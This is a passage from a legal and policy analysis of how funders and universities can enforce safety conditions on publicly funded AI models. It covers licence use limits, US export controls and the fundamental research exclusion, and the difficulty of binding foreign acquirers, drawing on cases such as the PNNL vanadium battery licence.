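Contracts, however, can sometimes protect what copyright does not. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a telephone database, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. But federal copyright law is less likely to override a promise not to design toxins than a promise not to copy, because designing toxins is further from copyright's subject. Henderson and Lemley themselves expect terms on responsible use to fare better than terms that forbid competition.

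Their argument also applies most strongly to models that anyone can download. In the invented case, the start-up signs a negotiated licence and the university keeps the weights confidential. The university would have a clear contract with a known company and the patent on the training method, and it could probably rely on trade secret law. It would lose most of these advantages if it posted the weights on a public website with a list of forbidden uses.

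Even a licence term that no court has tested can influence behaviour. A hosting site may remove a model distributed in breach of its licence, and a large company's lawyers may advise against a forbidden use. But a licence is unlikely to deter someone who is already prepared to commit a crime as serious as poisoning people. Use restrictions therefore work better against careless companies than against malicious individuals.

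A funder can also use the funding agreement to require the university to include a use limit in every licence. A university that omits the limit breaches the agreement, even if a court would not have enforced the limit against a licensee. This ensures that the limit appears in the licence, but does not make the licensee comply.

Legislation could fill that gap. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain AI providers to include a licence term that preserves a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley consider the law's reliance on private enforcement too optimistic. However, the Act itself also requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation, so that duty does not depend only on the contract. Congress could similarly give funders or universities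 a statutory right to enforce safety terms in licences for publicly funded models.

### The conflict with open source

Use limits also conflict with the usual meaning of open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, rejects licences that exclude particular fields of activity. It gives genetic research as an example of a use that a licence may not forbid. By this definition, BLOOM is not open source, although anyone can download it.

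The Department of Energy requires an open-source release for projects that use its open Bridge Agreement. A university using that agreement could not add a ban on toxin design to its licence without risking a breach, unless the department agreed to an exception.

Supporters of the definition have practical reasons for it. Developers often combine software from many sources, and checking a different list of forbidden uses for each part would be slow. Some combinations would be unlawful, because the widely used General Public License forbids anyone who passes on the software from adding restrictions. Vague limits could also discourage legitimate work. A laboratory developing an antidote might need to model the toxin, and its lawyers could not be sure that a ban on "harmful" uses allowed this.

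Defenders of use limits can answer that openness is only one aim of public funding, and that a developer who cannot restrict a risky model may not share it at all. Standard wording and an express exemption for defensive research can reduce the burden of these limits.

For the protein-design model, however, a public download with a ban on toxin design would be a poor compromise. It would not meet the funder's open-source requirement, and people who would ignore the ban could still download the weights. If the toxin test found no serious danger, the university could release the weights under an ordinary open-source licence. If it did find one, the university could publish any code that was safe to share and license the weights only to named recipients who had signed the use limits.

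## Export controls and the exemption for fundamental research

A university that publishes its model weights can mostly ignore export control law. If it shares them only with named recipients, it has to check whether any of them are foreign and whether it needs a government licence. A safety condition that keeps a dangerous model off the internet can therefore create new legal duties, including towards the students who helped build the model.

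### How export control applies to knowledge

The main US export controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The State Department has separate rules for military technology. The Commerce regulations apply to software and technology as well as goods. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing method. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. The bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and most items not on it can go to most countries without a licence.

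US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Under the definitions quoted in Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, people release technology when they let a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or when they describe it in speech or writing. A university may therefore need a licence before it shows a Chinese doctoral student a document that an American student can read without one. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose.

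Researchers have gone to prison for sharing controlled technical data with foreign nationals. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of breaking export rules on military technology. Roth had given graduate students from China and Iran access to technical data from an Air Force drone project he worked on.

### The two exclusions

The regulations generally do not cover published information, apart from some encryption code, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a journal, a conference or an open website.

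The other exclusion covers unpublished research results. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the regulations do not apply to such results if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. A project does not qualify if its researchers have agreed to limits meant to protect commercial secrets or national security. This exclusion lets foreign students do most work in American university laboratories without a licence.

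The exclusion does not cover controlled technology that a team brings in from outside. If a company lent the protein team a controlled model, the university might need a licence to share it with a foreign student, even if the team planned to publish everything it made with the model. Researchers can also lose the exclusion if they decide to keep a result confidential. They regain it once every restriction on publishing the result ends.

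### The 1985 directive

The exclusion grew out of a Cold War dispute over Soviet access to American science. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985).

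The directive states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify it. The agency should decide whether to do so before making the award, and review its awards periodically afterwards. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

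Many safety conditions restrict research without classifying it. An order to withhold a model's weights without classifying them looks like the kind of restriction the directive was meant to prevent. Classifying the model would comply with the directive but exclude every team member without a security clearance.

In practice the directive is a weak barrier. Export controls rest on a statute, so they fall within the directive's exception. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned universities that a careful reading revealed a loophole. An agency can also argue that a project whose results it plans to restrict was never fundamental research, because nobody would ordinarily publish those results. Only four years after the directive, the health department announced the artificial heart contract that Stanford refused, and that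 contract still included a publication veto.

The directive still appears to be in force. The George W. Bush administration confirmed it in 2001, and a 2025 update from COGR lists a new Defense Department commitment to it. The research security plans in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, neither repeal nor reaffirm the directive. They mostly concern who may take part in research, not what researchers may publish. They include automated vetting of proposals and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, such as companies on a US list of Chinese military companies.

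### The protein project with and without a restriction

Suppose the protein team includes a doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen. If the grant has no safety condition and the team intends to publish everything, the student can work on the data, code and model without an export licence. If the university then decides to license the weights to the start-up instead of publishing them, the weights become subject to the regulations, but the paper and the public code do not. The team can therefore lose the exclusion for its weights through a commercial decision, even if the grant contains no restriction.

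Now suppose the grant forbids the team to publish any result without the agency's approval. The researchers are no longer free to publish, so their new methods, code and weights are subject to the regulations from the start. The university has to check each one against the control list. If one needs a licence for China, colleagues may not share it with the student until the university has that licence.

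The university might not need any licences. The list covers technology for making certain toxins, but a general protein-design model may fall outside it because the weights are not specific to those toxins. A toxin test could weaken that case, because the better the model is at designing a listed toxin, the easier it is to argue that its weights contain controlled technology. The student is therefore most likely to lose access if the project is dangerous, while a harmless one would mainly mean extra paperwork.

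A narrower grant condition that restricted only the weights would do less damage, because research results qualify for the exclusion "to the extent that" researchers are free to publish them. The paper, the training method and the code should still qualify, and the student could keep working with them.

### Which terms cost a project the exclusion

The bureau's regulation settles some cases clearly and leaves others to interpretation.

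| Term in the grant | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| General duty to obey export laws | None |
| Short delay while the university checks for patentable inventions | None, if that is the review's only purpose |
| Review to remove confidential information that the sponsor supplied | None, if that is the review's only purpose |
| Duty to test the model and report the result | Probably none, if the team may publish whatever the result |
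| Duty to withhold weights that fail a test | Probably lost for those weights |
| Agency approval before publication | Lost until the agency approves |
| Ban on foreign nationals in the project | Lost on the usual reading, though the regulation is less strict |

Funders face a dilemma over the two terms on testing. A test does little for safety if the university can release a model that fails it, but if the grant forbids release after a failure, the researchers are not free to publish those weights. A funder could reduce the problem by having the restriction begin only when the model exceeds a stated score. Lawyers might still disagree about whether researchers who accept this condition are free to publish before the restriction begins. The bureau could settle the matter by adding a brief safety review to the kinds of review it already permits.

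The rule on foreign nationals is also less clear than universities' guidance suggests. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, tells its researchers that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no restrictions on team members' citizenship. However, a note in the regulation lists such restrictions among the government's "specific national security controls", and allows results to qualify if the team has satisfied the controls and is free to publish. A university that kept foreign nationals out as agreed could arguably share its results freely once it was free to publish them. Since the penalties are severe, cautious universities are likely to follow the stricter reading.

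A university might also argue that a toxin condition protects public health, and so is not a restriction for "proprietary or national security reasons". This argument could help with a condition that does not affect publication, but it would probably fail for a limit on publishing, because researchers must be free to publish "without restriction", whatever the reason for the limit.

Most of the Genesis Mission's safety terms seem compatible with the exclusion, because partners can comment on papers but not block them, and no one is required to withhold a high-risk artifact. An artifact would become subject to export rules only if the parties chose to keep it restricted. The Department of Energy must approve new "covered individuals" before they join a project. This requirement does not bar people based on citizenship, but a university would want the department to confirm in writing that it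 does not affect the exclusion.

### Controls on model weights

The United States first listed model weights as a controlled technology in January 2025, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, unless those weights were published. A protein-design model trained on a $3 million grant would have been far below that threshold, however good it was at designing toxins, because the threshold measured only computation.

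The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new controls cover chips and computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they restrict, for example, chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The repeal appears to leave the control list with no general entry for model weights, although a particular model could still fall under another entry.

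The government can also impose export controls on a single developer's models by letter, as it did in June 2026. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted certain "trusted partners" and foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department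 terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Mayer Brown identifies two novel claims in the order. The department treated the model itself as controlled technology, not just its weights or source code. It also treated remote access as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors doubt the department already has it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

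These claims also matter for university laboratories, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not machine-readable object code. If weights are more like object code, showing them to a foreign student in the United States is not an export. But the letter ending the order, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), expressly lifted the licence requirement for deemed exports of the models, so the department evidently thought the rule could apply.

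One of the two powers behind the June order applies only to items subject to the export regulations. The regulations normally don't cover a model that a university team intends to publish. If the team accepts a condition to withhold the weights, the department could more easily send the university a similar letter. That could be an advantage if the model is dangerous, but a university should know about it before signing.

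### Openly published weights

The regulations generally stop applying to model weights once a team has published them without restriction. Repealing the AI Diffusion Rule did not change this, because the exclusion for published information is older and more general. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of their weights on publication, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The November rule targets one of these, the computing power that a foreign company needs to train or run an advanced model.

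A licence that restricts use can make it less clear whether a model's weights count as published. If anyone can download the weights, they would probably still count under a licence that bans designing toxins, because the ban doesn't restrict sharing them. They would probably not count if the university approved each recipient.

The government could narrow the exclusion to address particular dangers. It already applies export rules to some published encryption code and to files posted online for 3D-printing guns. A similar exception for the weights of toxin-design models would raise the unsettled First Amendment question of whether weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections regardless of the answer.

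### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' access through a website, app or programming interface. The draft is narrower in this respect than the June order against Anthropic.

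The Chinese draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The American exclusion is broader because it also covers results that researchers intend to publish. A Chinese university might therefore need a licence to release a model based on a restricted technique for the first time, whereas an American one normally would not. The Netherlands also took a narrow view of the exclusion for basic research when it required an export licence for a paper on H5N1 bird flu in 2012.

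China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A foreign partner of a Chinese laboratory may therefore have to plan for one set of export rules on what it sends and another on what it receives.

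### What an export clause in a grant adds

A clause that requires a university to obey export law creates no new limit on what the university may share. But it lets the funder stop payments over a violation without waiting for the Commerce Department to bring a case.

Many funding terms go beyond export law by restricting people and institutions regardless of the technology. In July 2026, the National Science Foundation decided to ban funded projects from working with restricted entities and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). It had previously approved such work case by case. The Genesis Mission agreement makes foreign entities ineligible unless the Department of Energy grants a waiver, and requires the work to take place in the United States. The recipient must also send the department an annual list of everyone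 on the project.

Funders can also require universities to look for security problems in their research partnerships. In January 2026 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, tightened the security terms for its fundamental research (*The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*). It later ordered certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations and the exposure of their sensitive or export-controlled research. To stay eligible for federal research money, they had to report to the department by 31 August 2026 and end problematic partnerships. Export law punishes unlicensed transfers but does not generally require universities to search their partnerships for them.

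All these terms mainly concern espionage and national advantage, since they apply to harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. A safety clause could require the university to decide, before the first transfer, whether its weights are controlled, and to record who receives them. The record would be useful even when no licence was needed, because investigators would know where to look if a copy leaked.

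### What export control leaves out

In the invented case, the foreign firm's purchase of the start-up might be subject to investment screening, and moving the weights to the new owner's computers abroad would be an export. If the weights were controlled, the government could refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. The government can also stop an export of almost any item if the exporter knows the recipient will use it to make biological weapons. Export controls can therefore restrict a technology based on how it will be used as well as who will receive it.

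However, an export licence does not ordinarily depend on whether the developer has tested a model or built reliable safeguards. If the start-up stayed American-owned and sold toxin designs to careless American customers, it would not be exporting anything. The rules also don't help much with a model that is not controlled, because the start-up could send it to most countries without permission.

The order against Anthropic shows that a rule about nationality is poorly suited to a safety problem. The alleged flaw was a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. The order kept the models from American users only because Anthropic could not distinguish those users from foreigners in time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the flaw minor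 and common to other models. It suggests that without broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no choice but to issue more private orders like this one. A grant requiring a test of the safeguards before release would have addressed the flaw directly, but Anthropic had developed its models with private money.

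## Enforcing a condition after the technology passes to a foreign firm

An export licence can delay or block a transfer, but it does not usually bind the receiving firm to the university's safety terms. Either the firm has to agree to those terms, or a law has to impose similar duties on whoever holds the technology. How likely either is depends on how the firm obtained the technology.

### Why a new holder may owe nothing

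Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only its parties. Suppose a university promises a funding agency that anyone who receives a model's weights will test altered versions of the model, and a start-up that receives them promises the university that it will do so. A foreign firm that later gets the weights from the start-up has promised nothing to the agency or the university, so neither can sue it for breach of contract.

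The agency may not be able to sue the start-up either. GAO's *Actions Needed to Assess U.S. Manufacturing Policy and Protect Technology* (2024) notes that the government is not a party to licences for inventions it does not own. The university could fix this by naming the agency in the licence as a beneficiary with its own right to enforce the safety terms. US courts generally enforce such clauses.

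Property rights work differently because they also bind people who never agreed to them. Someone who buys a patent has to honour the licences the previous owner granted, but the previous owner's other promises may not bind the buyer. In DataTreasury v. Wells Fargo (2008), the Federal Circuit held that a patent's new owner did not have to follow an earlier owner's agreement to arbitrate disputes, because that agreement did not concern the use of the patent itself. A court might or might not hold a buyer to an earlier owner's duty to test models, so a careful university would have the buyer sign an agreement accepting that duty.

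A US patent also gives no control over what a company makes and uses in another country, even if the technology came from the United States. In Microsoft v. AT&T (2007), Microsoft had sent master copies of Windows abroad, where manufacturers copied the software onto computers. AT&T held a US patent on a way of processing speech that the computers could perform once Windows was installed. US law forbids supplying the components of a patented invention from the United States for assembly abroad, but the Supreme Court held that Microsoft had not supplied the copies installed on the computers, because the manufacturers made them abroad.

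The protein-design weights could leave the country in the same way, as one file that the new owner can copy as often as it likes. To use patent law against that owner, the university would need a patent in the owner's country. A US patent might not stop the owner from importing into the US a model it trained abroad with the university's method. Importing a product of a patented process can infringe, but the Federal Circuit held in Bayer v. Housey (2003) that this rule covers physical goods and not information.

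### Assignment, licence, purchase and copying

A university that assigns its patent to a foreign firm still owes the agency whatever it promised in the grant. The firm owes what it agreed to in the assignment, along with the duties that federal law attaches to the invention. For example, the government keeps its free licence and can exercise its march-in right against the new owner. The agency's best remedy is to withhold the approval that a non-profit university needs before the sale. After the sale, the agency can generally enforce the condition only against the university, unless the assignment gave it rights against the firm.

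A foreign licensee owes its duties to the university under the licence, which usually names the law that governs it. A sublicensee owes its duties to the start-up, which may have no interest in enforcing them. The university can end the start-up's licence, but the wording of both agreements determines whether the sublicence ends too. An American judgment can also be hard to enforce abroad. Courts in most countries, including China, are more willing to enforce the decisions of private arbitrators, because their governments have joined the 1958 New York Convention. A university that licenses its model abroad may therefore be better off with an arbitration clause than with a right to sue in its home state.

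If a foreign firm buys the start-up, the start-up is still a party to the licence and still has to test altered versions, and an American court can still order it to do so. A ban on assigning the licence would not normally stop the purchase. In Meso Scale v. Roche (2013), a Delaware court held that BioVeris had not assigned its contracts when a Roche subsidiary merged into it, because BioVeris survived the merger as a Roche company and still held the contracts.

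The new parent has not agreed to the safety terms. It could move the start-up's engineers and computers abroad and leave the university with a contract that binds only an empty company. To guard against this, a strong change-of-ownership clause requires the university's consent before the purchase and the parent's signature on the safety terms. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases for national security risks, can also make a buyer accept conditions, but a university cannot count on it to consider toxin tests.

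If someone who never signed an agreement copies the weights, the main remedy is trade secret law. The US statute covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or part of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. Motorola used it against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios that had hired engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who took thousands of confidential files with them. In 2024 an appeals court upheld an award that counted Hytera's sales around the world. But a firm that used the protein model privately might have no sales on which a court could base damages, and might leave no sign that it had a copy.

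### The old and new manufacturing rules

The Department of Energy's patent appendices for the Genesis Mission include two rules about manufacturing in the United States. The older one, from the Bayh-Dole Act, bars a recipient from granting an exclusive right to use or sell an invention in the United States unless the licensee agrees to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. If the licensee breaks that agreement, the department can exercise its march-in rights.

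Companies found ways around this rule. According to GAO, the department identified three gaps that lawfully allowed products to be made in foreign factories: a university could grant non-exclusive licences, a company could license only the right to use and sell the invention abroad, or a company that had received the federal money could manufacture the product itself.

The newer rule, based on the department's 2021 determination of exceptional circumstances, closes these gaps by applying to every product and every holder. It also flows down "to any entity, at any tier", and each licence must contain it, so a foreign sublicensee could not claim that it never agreed to the rule.

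The penalties depend on who breaks the rule. If the department makes a final written finding that a licensee is in breach, that licence becomes void. If the recipient is in breach, the department can demand title after giving the recipient a chance to comment. The demand transfers title to every invention made under the agreement, including foreign patents and applications. The recipient gets no compensation and loses the right to use the inventions itself unless the department grants it a new licence.

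A university that left the clause out of one licence could therefore lose all its patents from the project, which gives it a strong reason to check its contracts. It would also have a hard time in court, because judges in such cases accept an agency's findings of fact unless they are, for example, arbitrary or unsupported by substantial evidence, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Licensees have reason to worry too, and Crowell & Moring's *Executive Branch Focus on Federally Funded Inventions* (2025) suggests that they negotiate a right to copies of any notice accusing the patent owner of non-compliance.

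Enforcement is weakest when ownership changes. If a new owner gains control of a company that holds rights in the invention, the company must keep complying and tell the department within six months, but it does not need approval for the change. In the hypothetical case, the foreign buyer could move the weights on the first day, and the start-up could report the purchase six months later.

The simplified version of the appendix addresses the privity problem by stating that the clause's obligations "constitute a contract between the subcontractor and DOE", so the department could enforce them against a subcontractor directly. The start-up is a licensee, so this sentence would not apply to it, but a funder could easily extend the wording to licensees.

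### What the Genesis terms do about weights

The manufacturing rule applies to inventions. The separate foreign-access term in the data appendix for proprietary projects covers weights, but only indirectly. Although the appendix defines an AI artifact to include weights, its transfer bans do not use that definition. They apply to "Non-Public Data", meaning recorded information in any form that has not been distributed to the public without restriction. This should include unpublished weights.

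The appendix's terms survive the end of the agreement, but the ban lasts only two years outside the countries of concern. If a Canadian buyer of the start-up waited until those two years were over, the university would not need the department's approval.

The term also doesn't clearly cover a purchase. It forbids the recipient to give foreign-controlled entities access to the data or to let others do so, but the start-up already had the weights when it was American. The department could argue that leaving the weights with the start-up after the sale allows a foreign-controlled entity access. A buyer could answer that nobody gave it anything new. Adding a sentence that requires a licensee to return or lock the weights before control changes would settle the question.

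Under the bankruptcy clause, a rights holder immediately loses all its rights and access if it gets into serious financial trouble and the department judges that this creates an unmanageable risk of a transfer to a country of concern. Under US bankruptcy law, a clause that cancels a contract because one side has become insolvent is often unenforceable, though there are exceptions that cover many patent licences. The clause might therefore fail when a holder goes bankrupt.

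Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) has a faster reporting rule, which requires participants in laboratory-led projects to "immediately" alert the contracting officer to any change that increases ownership or control by a country of concern. If the resulting risk is serious and cannot be reduced, the department may withhold payment or end the agreement. The rule applies only while the agreement is in force, so it would not cover a sale two years after the research ended.

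None of these terms depends on whether the technology is dangerous, although a drafter could replace the manufacturing duty with a toxin test and keep the rest of that clause.

### The vanadium battery

The best-documented American case of a licence condition failing abroad involves a battery. The condition concerned jobs rather than safety, but it depended on the same kinds of promise and oversight as a safety condition would. NPR's *The U.S. made a breakthrough battery discovery* (2022) is the source for most of the story.

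In 2006, scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a Department of Energy laboratory in Washington state, began work on a better vanadium redox flow battery, which stores energy in tanks of liquid. After six years and more than $15 million of public money, they had a recipe for one that held about twice as much energy as earlier versions. The lead scientist, Gary Yang, left to found UniEnergy Technologies and took a licence to the technology in 2012. The licence required the company to sell a certain number of batteries in the United States and to manufacture them substantially there.

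Yang could not find American investors, because banks wanted a faster return than batteries offered. A Chinese manufacturer, Dalian Rongke Power, and its parent company invested and helped with production. Over the next few years, more and more of the work moved to China. UniEnergy then gave Rongke a sublicence to make the batteries there (in 2017 according to NPR and GAO, or 2016 according to the department's investigators). Yang admitted to NPR that UniEnergy had not met the licence's terms. It had sold only a few batteries in the United States, including one for the US Navy, and those were made in China. Yang also said that neither the laboratory nor the department had ever raised the matter.

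UniEnergy had pledged its licence as security for a loan, on which it defaulted in 2020. The next buyer was Vanadis Power, a Dutch company that planned to keep making the batteries in China at first and open a factory in Germany later. On 7 July 2021 a UniEnergy official emailed a manager at the laboratory to request approval for the transfer. The manager asked a second UniEnergy employee to confirm the request, got an answer an hour and a half later, and transferred the licence. Vanadis had already mentioned its plan to manufacture in China on its website.

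Forever Energy, an American competitor that wanted its own licence, warned the department repeatedly for more than a year that UniEnergy was breaking the terms of its licence. Officials replied that UniEnergy was complying. In February 2022, PNNL was still advertising that two partner companies were bringing the technology to market, and was offering a third licence (PNNL 2022). UniEnergy's licence ended only after NPR sent the department written questions that summer, with a timeline of events.

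The department's investigators reported in the autumn. They blamed frequent staff turnover and poor records, and found it hard to understand why the laboratory had kept excusing UniEnergy "despite years of apparent non-compliance" (Storrow, 2022, *DOE*). The laboratory had approved the transfer to Vanadis because it considered UniEnergy compliant at the time. The investigators accepted that terminating the licence would have been complicated because it was security for the loan. But they concluded that the laboratory probably had several reasonable grounds for refusing the transfer, though a refusal might have led to a court challenge.

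NPR and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Technology Made in China* (2022) describe a violation of the licence, while the department's review found that everyone had complied with the laws and regulations on US manufacturing. These accounts can both be right, because the statutory preference for US manufacturing covers only exclusive licences and this one was non-exclusive. The laboratory had gone beyond the statute by writing a manufacturing promise into the contract, but then did not enforce it.

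Ending the licence did not bring the technology back. Rongke announced on 31 December 2025 that a 1,000 megawatt-hour vanadium battery in Xinjiang had started operating, the first flow battery of that size according to Energy-Storage.news' *World's first gigawatt-hour-scale flow battery project goes into operation in China* (2026). It is unclear how much this battery owes to the American recipe. Either way, an American patent cannot stop a Chinese company from making batteries for use in China.

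### What the monitoring missed

The laboratory could have discovered the breach by asking where the batteries came from and reading a buyer's website. The department told NPR that its reviews often rely on "good faith disclosures" by companies, so detecting a breach often depends on the licensee reporting it.

GAO then looked at all 17 of the department's laboratories and surveyed 19 universities. It found that, after signing a licence, three of the laboratories and one of the universities went beyond the licensee's own reports to check who owned the company. Checks before signing also varied. One laboratory examined any foreign shareholder with more than 5 per cent of a company, while another ignored those with less than half.

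GAO also read the standard exclusive licences of 13 laboratories and 13 universities to see how well they covered the ways a technology can end up with a foreign firm. The table shows how many had a clause GAO considered comprehensive and how many had none.

| Subject of the clause | Laboratories: comprehensive | Laboratories: none | Universities: comprehensive | Universities: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
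| Change of control | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Transfer of the licence | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sublicensing | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bankruptcy | 8 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The clause most often missing was one to stop a licensee from pledging the licence as security for a loan. Nine of the laboratory licences and seven of the university ones lacked it, the same omission that had hurt PNNL.

Universities get less supervision than laboratories, although they held 548 of the department's 1,411 active patent licences in 2022. The department had the right to oversee how universities monitored their licensees but did not, and only one of the 13 university licences required reports on US manufacturing. GAO made six recommendations, including a review of university licensing. The department agreed with them, but GAO still lists all six as open in its latest update, from April 2025.

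A toxin test would be harder to monitor than a manufacturing promise. A competitor can find out where a battery is made, but nobody outside the start-up would notice if it altered a model and skipped the test. A funder would need regular reports, a right to inspect the start-up's logs, and someone with the time to read them.

Enforcement by the department can work. GAO reports that past enforcement led to four settlements, in which laboratories, universities or licensees made more than $100 million in binding commitments to manufacture in the United States.

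### Israel's approval and payment rule

Israel has long funded industrial research and controlled where the results go. The Israel Innovation Authority (2025), the state agency that awards the money, publishes a translation of the governing law. If a funding programme's rules require approval, nobody may send know-how from a funded project abroad, or license it to a foreign entity, without the consent of the agency's research committee. The penalty is three years in prison. Because this is a criminal law, it applies even to people who never signed the funding agreement, at least while Israel can enforce it against them.

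The law has separate rules for the purchase of a company. The company must report a change of control, and a foreign investor that becomes a significant direct shareholder must sign an undertaking to the agency. This resolves the privity problem because the investor makes its own promise to the state. But the fine for not reporting is weak, at 6,000 shekels (roughly $2,000), and the company first gets 45 days to correct the failure.

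A company can transfer grant-funded know-how out of Israel if it makes a payment. The Israel Innovation Authority calculates the payment from the grant, the sale price and the company's research spending, and deducts royalties already paid. The payment is at least the grant plus interest, minus those royalties, and at most six times the grant plus interest. The maximum drops to three times if the buyer promises to keep the research jobs in Israel for at least three years.

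Suppose the start-up were Israeli and had received a $3 million grant, which covered 20 per cent of its $15 million research spending. Suppose also that the start-up had paid $0.5 million in royalties. The usual idea behind the formula is that the state's share of the sale price equals the grant's share of the research spending. If so, the payments would be as follows, leaving out interest.

| Sale price | 20 per cent, minus royalties | Payment | Payment if the jobs stay |
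|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million (minimum) | $2.5 million (minimum) |
| $40 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $100 million | $19.5 million | $18 million (maximum) | $9 million (maximum) |

Most companies pay far less than the maximum. According to the agency, the median start-up between 2005 and 2024 repaid less than 1.5 times its grant, which would be under $4.5 million for this grant.

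The payment does nothing for safety because it depends on the technology's price. A harmless but valuable model would cost more to export than a dangerous one that few people wanted. The approval could do more, because the law bars the company from exporting know-how until it has met the approval's conditions to the committee's satisfaction. One of those conditions could be a toxin test.

### Taking the money back

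Two American laws rely on repayment instead of approval. The CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor factories, includes a "technology clawback". A company must refund its whole award if, during the award's term, it knowingly does joint research with a foreign entity of concern or licenses technology to one. This applies only in fields that the Commerce Department has told the company raise national security concerns.

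A second 2022 law covers research awards to small businesses. A company must repay its award if its ownership or structure changes in a way that the agency considers a risk to national security. This is closer to the invented case, because buying the start-up could trigger repayment even if no technology had moved yet. However, the law would apply only if the start-up itself had received such an award, and in the invented case the grant went to the university.

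A clawback deters a company only if the award is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. The chip maker TSMC won an award of up to $6.6 billion, which it would be unlikely to risk over one licence. Having to return $3 million would hardly deter a buyer willing to pay $100 million for the start-up. Even if the agency recovers its money, it gains no say over what the new owner does with the model.

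### Rights to object and to block

Under Horizon Europe, the EU can reserve a right to object to transfers and exclusive licences of results when it sets the terms of a call for proposals. If it does, then for up to four years after the project a recipient must notify the funder before transferring ownership of results, or granting an exclusive licence, to an organisation in a country outside both the EU and the programme. In the notice, the recipient must assess the effect on EU interests, including competitiveness, ethical principles and security. The funder normally has 60 days to object, and it may attach conditions instead of refusing. A recipient that transfers results must also pass its obligations on to the new owner.

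This procedure could include a toxin test with almost no change, since the recipient already has to write about ethics and security. But it doesn't cover non-exclusive licences, so a European university could license its model weights to ten foreign companies on those terms without having to notify anyone under this rule.

The UK uses a general national security law, which applies whether or not the research was publicly funded. In July 2022 the business secretary blocked a licence from the University of Manchester to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. It would have let the Chinese company use the university's designs for image sensors that process images on the chip. The government thought the technology might have military uses. Such a law can therefore apply to a university licence as well as to the purchase of a company.

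The UK's National Security and Investment Act covers ideas and information of economic value and lists software and algorithms as examples, so it very probably covers model weights. Ministers can approve a deal subject to conditions, but only to address a risk to national security. A model that designs toxins could well present such a risk, but a lesser danger might not qualify.

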